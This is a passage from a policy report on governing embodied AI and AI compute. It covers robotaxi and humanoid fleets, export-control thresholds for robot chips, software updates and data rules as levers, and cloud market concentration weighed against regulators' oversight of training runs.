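| Baidu's Apollo Go | Not published | 30 cities, including Dubai | Tests under way in London and Hong Kong |

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives Waymo's fleet size and target, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists the countries. In September, about two thirds of Waymo's cars were in three areas, with more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). California's regulator collects trip data, which give a firmer measure of use. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September.

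Baidu's progress is harder to judge. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter. That would take roughly 1,500 cars if each covered 250 kilometres a day. With Pony AI's and WeRide's fleets, the three Chinese companies would have about 6,000 cars, more than Waymo has, although WeRide's total may include other kinds of vehicle.

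A count of 30 cities is also a poor measure of service. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that some are at the testing stage and others have fully driverless rides. In Wuhan, long Baidu's showcase, commercial service stopped citywide after many cars broke down in late March. Some areas later reopened, but in November Baidu was still running road tests to prepare for a wider return. The WeRide figures above also come from 虎嗅网.

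### Robots and compute side by side

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | about 10% | 72% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 59% | 6% |
| Humanoids made, first half of 2026 | over 97% | under 3% |
| Driverless taxis, by operator's nationality | about 6,000, partly estimated | about 4,000 for Waymo alone |

Different countries lead in robots and in compute. The two are closest in robotaxis, where counting Tesla and Amazon's Zoox would increase the American total.

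China can lead in robots with a tenth of the compute partly because robot models have been small. OpenVLA, an open model for controlling robot arms that American researchers released in 2024, trained for 14 days on 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is about 10^22 FLOP. OpenVLA was built on a language model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, which adds about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is about a hundredth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. A Chinese company renting 760 H100s abroad, the most that one site can supply without a US licence, could repeat all of this training 28 times in 100 days.

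Restricting training compute therefore gives the United States little control over robots of this kind. It may gain more control if the best robots come to depend on frontier models. Google DeepMind builds its Gemini Robotics models on Gemini, which probably helps a robot that has to understand an unfamiliar kitchen much more than one that sorts parcels. But in 2025 Google DeepMind released a version that runs entirely on the robot, so even robots that depend on a large training run may work offline.

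### A million robot computers

Nvidia advertises the fastest version of Jetson Thor, its computer for robots, at 2,070 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,280, above the 4,800 at which US export controls apply to a chip whatever its purpose.

That calculation is wrong, though. The advertised speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips weights set to zero, and the export rules count speed without it. Thor's speed then halves:

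1,035 × 4 = 4,140 TPP

The 2023 text of the controls exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Thor is therefore exempt, with a TPP about 14% below that limit. A data-centre chip with the same TPP would almost certainly need a licence for China, because the limits for those chips start at 1,600, depending on performance per square millimetre. The November rule on remote access doesn't count Thors towards a total either, since it covers only chips in the controlled categories. But a successor 16% faster would reach 4,800, so robot computers may not stay exempt.

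If a million robots each carried one of these Nvidia modules, their combined TPP would be 4.14 billion, equal to that of 262,000 H100s. That is a quarter of the Abilene campus's TPP and nearly enough to train GPT-6 Astra in 100 days. At the launch price of $2,999 each, the modules would cost $3 billion, compared with about $8 billion for a quarter of Abilene. However, this comparison leaves out several things.

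**Memory.** Each Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so one robot could train a model with at most 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Thor calculates about a quarter as fast as an H100 but reads its memory only about a twelfth as fast, so its processor would often be idle while data loads.

Sending 8 billion 16-bit weight changes over a 60-megabit-per-second connection takes 36 minutes, far too long to repeat after every training step. DiLoCo and heavy compression would help, but they reduce quality. Epoch AI's rule for estimating that loss implies that training a million separate copies would waste about 93% of the compute, though nobody has tested close to that many.

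A Thor chip can draw 130 watts, so a fleet of a million would draw up to 130 megawatts, which is modest, but batteries limit when the chips can train. A humanoid with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run the chip at full power for about 15 hours if it never moved, so any training would have to wait until it was charging.

**Availability.** If the robots work 16 hours a day, they are free for only a third of the day. Together with the loss from so many copies, this cuts the fleet's usable compute from 262,000 H100-equivalents to about 6,000. That estimate doesn't account for slow memory or for owners who refuse to take part.

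A fleet of robots or vehicles would be better at running trained models than training them, because each machine can answer questions independently. In October 2025, Elon Musk suggested using idle Teslas this way. A fleet could also generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

Makers have shipped only about 51,000 humanoid robots since the start of 2025. If every one had a Thor computer, together they would have about as much computing power as 13,000 H100s, or a little over half of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. The actual total is lower because many have slower computers.

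### Which government holds which lever

A government can reach embodied AI at several points, and they differ mainly in whether they affect machines already in use.

| Lever | Who holds it | Effect on machines already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly the United States, then China | None at once, but improvement may slow |
| On-board chips | The United States for Nvidia's designs, Taiwan for their manufacture, China for its own | None |
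| Software updates | The government that can compel the maker or operator | Can change or disable every connected machine |
| Data export | The country where the machine collects data | None at once, but the maker learns less |
| Safety approval | The country, state or city of use | Can take them out of service |
| Import bans | The country of use | Usually none |
| Export licences for machines | The country of manufacture | None, except through spare parts and software |

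One country's data rules and another's compute rules can together prevent a company from training AI on data it has collected. In January 2025, Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla send its training video abroad and that the US government would not let Tesla train in China. Tesla used public videos of Chinese streets instead. The United States also restricts data transfers. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers to China of sensitive data about Americans, including their precise locations. A humanoid robot or car that sends data to a Chinese maker could easily collect such information.

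The power to approve driverless vehicles gives local governments more influence than their share of compute would suggest. In 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, which then stopped operating across the United States and never restarted its taxi service. In response to the Wuhan case, regulators ordered checks across the industry and several operators slowed their expansion, 虎嗅网 reports.

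Ordinary product-safety law also applies to robots. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. For cars, UN Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Without such a rule, a regulator could approve one version of a car's software and later find a different one on the road.

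The US connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bans imports of passenger vehicles with automated-driving or connectivity software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027. A ban on connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control can't avoid the rule by building connected cars in America. The rule exempts software written before March 17, 2026, but only if no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it afterwards, so it is clearly aimed at continuing access, including through updates. The rule does not cover humanoid robots.

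Companies that want to ship large robots with legs out of China, or the joints and software for robots, will need a government licence from December 29, 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots, so Beijing could use these licences to delay a foreign robotics programme, much as Washington can delay a foreign data centre.

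### One van in three countries

Waymo buys vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and fits them with its own computers and sensors (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Suppose it sends one to London.

China controls the supply of vans and could block further exports, but it would have trouble interfering with the vans Waymo already has. Waymo has said the vans arrive without Zeekr's connectivity system, which also helps them comply with the connected-vehicle rule when they enter the United States for fitting out.

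The United States has the most influence over how the van drives. Google's data centres train the model, Waymo's engineers write the updates, and an American court or sanctions order could force Waymo to stop supporting the van. If Waymo switched off bookings and remote help, the taxi service would end, though the van could still steer and brake.

Britain can regulate Waymo's van without owning any AI chips. It decides whether the van may carry passengers, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to have government authorisation, which the government can suspend. British data-protection law also applies to the recordings of London streets that Waymo sends to California. If Britain stopped those transfers, the van would keep driving, but Waymo would learn less about London from it.

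In Pony AI's trial in Zagreb, a Chinese company supplies the vehicle, the model and the updates, the United States can restrict the Nvidia chips on board, and Croatian and EU authorities decide whether the vehicle can operate. Croatia is in much the same position as Britain, regardless of which country trained the driving model.

### Where updates concentrate control

One company may control machines spread across thousands of streets and factories. In December 2023, US safety regulators obtained a recall of about 2 million Teslas over the driver-assistance system Autopilot, and Tesla sent the fix over the air. Such updates give regulators a convenient way to change a whole fleet through one company, but a mistaken or malicious update could spread just as quickly.

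By this measure, humanoids may be more concentrated than data centres. The makers' shares for the third quarter give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of between 1,950 and 2,050, against roughly 1,250 for ownership of AI compute. The humanoid figure is changing fast, and Counterpoint Research's shares for the first half of the year gave nearly 2,900. It also overstates the makers' control, because many buyers of Unitree's research robots install their own software, and a maker that sends no updates has no control over a robot after selling it.

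A government that wants to govern robots and vehicles through their software updates needs authority over whoever signs those updates. The US government can compel Waymo or Tesla, but both it and the EU can compel AgiBot, a Chinese company, only by threatening its access to their markets.

Running the model locally removes that dependence if the owner can also refuse updates. Someone who downloads an open robot model and keeps the robot offline can go on using it whatever the developer, the cloud provider or either government later decides. That protects a hospital from a foreign shutdown, but it also protects someone who has removed the robot's safety limits, because authorities would have to find the machine itself.

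A partial disconnection is possible too. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that Yutong could remotely access its battery and power controls, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. This access all went through one SIM card. Ruter could remove the card and keep the bus running, but it would lose the other services that used the connection.

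## Weighing easier oversight against market power

AI developers have trouble leaving a cloud provider, and competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the EU have been investigating why. This matters for AI governance because a rule that uses a few providers as checkpoints works best while those providers stay dominant. Much of the burden of that dominance falls on other companies, which may pay more, wait longer for chips and depend on a supplier that also competes with them.

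Concentration harms the public too. A Microsoft outage from November 12 to 14, 2026 affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). A government that relies on the largest providers to monitor AI developers also has a reason to treat those providers leniently in competition cases.

### How dominance sustains itself

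Large data centres cost so much that few companies can build them. The chips at Abilene cost about $31 billion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, argued in 2023 that owners who have spent so much have strong incentives to promote ever larger models and keep customers in their own clouds. Newcomers can borrow, as CoreWeave did that year, raising $2.3 billion with its H100 chips as collateral.

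In-house chips make it harder for customers to leave a cloud company. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that cloud companies have typically offered the chips they design only through their own clouds. A developer that writes its software for Amazon's Trainium therefore has to switch chips if it leaves Amazon. Nvidia's software ties developers to Nvidia, but they can rent Nvidia chips almost anywhere. In-house chips therefore make the market less dependent on Nvidia but make customers more dependent on their cloud company. Google's customers may become less dependent on it if Broadcom sells Google's TPU chips directly to other companies.

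Moving between clouds takes time even without a change of chip. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, notes that OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's public code suggests that the company was still moving 17 months later.

Exit fees, which providers charge for moving data out, get a lot of attention from regulators but probably matter little to frontier developers. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which would cost about $5,400 to move at a typical list price of $0.09 a gigabyte. Even ten petabytes of video would cost less than $1 million to move, while in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion. Exit fees are a bigger problem for ordinary businesses, which may have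 large archives and much smaller budgets.

### Investments that come back as cloud revenue

Cloud providers also invest in AI developers, which then agree to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. The FTC collected these publicly reported figures up to January 2025:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
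| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Suppose a provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends $4 billion on its services. If those services cost $2.5 billion to supply, the provider has in effect paid $2.5 billion for its shares. An investor without data centres would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same shares. The provider's risk is also limited, because it can rent the chips to someone else if the developer fails, as one provider pointed out in an internal document.

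The contracts also included non-financial terms. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and at least one partnership barred the developer from releasing a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud.

These ties have since loosened for the biggest developers. OpenAI now rents from at least five providers. In 2023, Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, about five weeks of its current compute spending. Newer contracts may bind Anthropic more tightly, and adding a supplier is easier than leaving one. Small developers have less bargaining power. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't commit to long contracts.

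### What the authorities have done

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about three partnerships between the cloud providers and the AI developers. A year later, its staff warned in a report that the partnerships could limit other developers' access to chips, make switching harder and give cloud providers sensitive information. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. No enforcement action over the partnerships seems to have followed.

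Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has won some changes. Its *Cloud services market investigation* ran from October 2023 to July 2025. The investigation found that Amazon and Microsoft hold significant market power, and that exit fees and poor compatibility between clouds restrict switching, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority published commitments by Amazon Web Services and Microsoft*. It recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them.

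On March 31, 2026, the CMA instead accepted commitments that Tech Policy Press describes as non-binding. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped fees for customers moving their data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between providers. It plans another update in spring 2027 and hasn't ruled out a full cloud investigation.

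Kip Meek, who chaired the original inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic, but Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. Early results support Meek on exit fees, which were the easiest part to fix.

The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software and is due to make a final decision by February 13, 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). The designation could affect cloud competition too, because the CMA wants to examine how Microsoft licenses its software to rival cloud providers.

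The EU has gone furthest, designating Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act on December 8, 2026. They are the first cloud services with that status. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the companies six months to comply. They must let customers move their data continuously and switch between software services, and Kirkwood notes that breaches can cost up to 10% of global turnover. Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

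The Act fits AI training poorly. Few of its duties were written with cloud computing in mind, and a third EU investigation is examining whether the duties work for the sector. The Commission also chose the two largest providers in the EU's general cloud market, but left out Google. The ownership estimates for AI compute give those two perhaps 29% of the world total between them and Google about 25%. Microsoft has complained about Google's omission, and its complaint has merit for AI compute.

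However, AI did influence the decision. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) found in June that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when businesses choose a cloud. A year earlier, the CMA considered AI's influence on cloud competition limited but likely to grow, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance*.

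The OECD can't impose remedies, but its analysis is useful to authorities that can. The analysis describes concentration further up the supply chain, where Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs. Opening the cloud market would leave Nvidia and TSMC in place, so a government could still count new chips at those two companies even if hundreds of others rented the chips out.

### Evidence of competition

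Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), which Amazon Web Services commissioned and paid for, makes the opposing case. It reports more than 100 suppliers of compute for generative AI and says several specialist clouds at least doubled their revenue in a year. Rental prices for popular AI chips fell from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to under $2 in 2024. In a Google Cloud survey, 93% of AI developers and users either used several clouds or combined a cloud with their own machines.

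The study acknowledges that it can't tell whether customers could substitute one of the 100 suppliers for another. This matters because a company that can rent out 500 chips competes for small jobs but not for a frontier training run. The survey has a similar weakness, since most businesses that use AI never train a large model. The study also cites an estimate that the three largest clouds might account for nearly 96% of new AI projects in public clouds, which is hard to reconcile with its general picture of the market.

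Lower prices are better evidence, though they also reflect the easing of the 2023 shortage and the arrival of faster chips. Specialist clouds have grown fast, with CoreWeave's capacity increasing about 19-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. But the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute also rose over roughly the same period, and some of the specialists' growth comes from the hyperscalers, since Microsoft rents capacity from them and resells it.

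Competition therefore looks strong for running and adapting existing models, but much weaker for the largest training runs. The customers who benefit most from this competition are generally too small to interest a regulator focused on frontier AI.

### When the provider competes with its customers

Customer checks could give a cloud provider information about its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own models, and SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic while training Grok. To classify Anthropic's workloads, SpaceX would need to study when Anthropic trains, on how many chips and for how long. If Anthropic also had to explain why it wanted the compute, SpaceX would learn something about Anthropic's plans.

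Cloud providers already receive sensitive business information through partnerships with AI developers. The FTC found that one provider saw weekly data on its partner's revenue, and that at least one planned to train its own models on a partner's outputs. Another company's documents mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. None of this has been found illegal, and the partners had agreed to share at least some of the information. Developers subject to mandatory checks would have less choice about what to share.

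A provider that can slow or suspend suspicious jobs could misuse that power. Even a false alarm raised in good faith would help the provider's own model team if it delayed a rival for two weeks. The provider might also be too lenient with a valuable customer. Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year, so a month's suspension could cost SpaceX up to $1.25 billion if Anthropic stopped paying during it.

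The AI Now Institute points to the past use of non-discrimination rules to limit monopoly power over critical infrastructure. For AI compute, such a rule could require a provider to apply the same checks, waiting times and grounds for suspension to rivals, partners and its own model team. To check compliance, a regulator would need records of how the provider treated each of them.

Fixed compliance costs create a different problem because they weigh more on small providers. If identity checks, monitoring software and audits cost every provider $10 million a year, CoreWeave would pay about $12 per H100-equivalent. A cloud with 10,000 H100s would pay $1,000 per chip, or nearly 6% of the revenue from renting each one continuously at $2 an hour. The smaller cloud might have to raise its prices or give up training customers.

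The threshold determines whether the smaller cloud faces that cost. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can complete about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A duty starting at 10^25 FLOP would cover that cloud, but one starting at 10^26 would apply only if a customer rented the whole site for most of a year.

### How many providers a regulator can watch

Breaking up the largest owners would give a regulator more companies to watch, but their number matters less than their size. If each of the five hyperscalers split into equal halves, the concentration index for AI compute would fall from about 1,250 to 640, and the regulator would have to bind ten companies instead of five to cover the same 71%. Each would still have at least 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 275,000 needed for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. One provider could therefore still see a whole run.

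If the same chips were split equally among 100 companies, each would have about 142,000. A developer would then need at least two providers for a record-size training run, and no single provider would see all of it. Competition starts to weaken this kind of oversight when the typical provider has too few chips to host the training runs it is supposed to notice. Frontier runs are growing, so this could happen even if no large provider is broken up.

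Separating clouds from model developers would mean, for example, that Google had to run its data centres as a separate company. DeepMind would become a customer, so the new company would have bills and contracts to show an inspector. It would also have less reason to favour DeepMind over Anthropic. Google would lose some of the benefits of designing its chips and models together, and those benefits may be large. None of the authorities' measures so far comes close to requiring such a separation.

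Most of the practices that competition authorities object to don't help regulators oversee AI training. Exit fees, exclusive contracts and chips that customers can rent from only one cloud make it hard for customers to switch providers, but oversight depends on good records of what those customers do. Authorities can act against these practices while leaving the providers large enough to host a frontier training run.

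### Comparing remedies

| Remedy | Effect on competition | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Separating compliance staff from sales and model teams | Developers can rent from rivals with less fear | Customers may disclose more, but leaks are hard to detect |
| Outside audits of providers | Can expose unfair treatment of rivals, though fees weigh on small clouds | Can expose leniency towards partners |
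| Portability | Makes switching easier, mainly for ordinary businesses | Makes it easier to divide training between clouds |
| Common reporting standards | Lower costs for small clouds | Let a regulator add up one customer's use of several clouds |
| Public compute | Helps researchers and start-ups, but may send money to the largest clouds | Gives the government a view of its own machines only |

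Separating staff will be difficult where companies already work closely together. The FTC found that employees sometimes spent most of their time inside a partner company. A safer design would limit what the provider learns. The provider needs to know who the customer is and how many chips it uses, but the customer could tell the regulator directly what the compute is for.

Auditors could compare how long a provider took to approve its own team, its partners and its rivals, and check a sample of the jobs it decided not to report. The auditors would be more credible if the regulator chose them, because a provider that picks its own auditor can also replace that auditor.

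Portability creates the clearest conflict between making oversight easier and limiting market power. The links that Amazon and Microsoft are building to rivals' data centres help customers use several clouds, but could also help a developer split a training run between them. The added risk is probably small, because Google has already trained a model across regions over ordinary data-centre links. A simple safeguard would be to transfer a customer's running compute total along with its data, so that changing providers didn't reset the count.

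That total would mean little unless providers calculated it in the same way. One provider might use an H100's 16-bit peak speed and report a run as 10^26 FLOP, while another used the 8-bit speed and reported the same run as 2 × 10^26. A common standard would remove these differences, and small clouds could buy the same reporting software instead of writing their own. A reporting standard should come before the other remedies because it helps with both aims and makes audits and portability work better.

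The effect of public compute on market power depends on who owns the machines. The AI Now Institute warned that the original plan for a US national AI research resource would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies. That would have helped academics while giving the dominant providers another large customer. A state that buys its own machines avoids this, but a machine the size of JUPITER adds little competition at the frontier. Governments could also rent from smaller clouds on the condition that they follow a common reporting standard. This would give those clouds revenue and a reason to adopt the standard before any law requires it.
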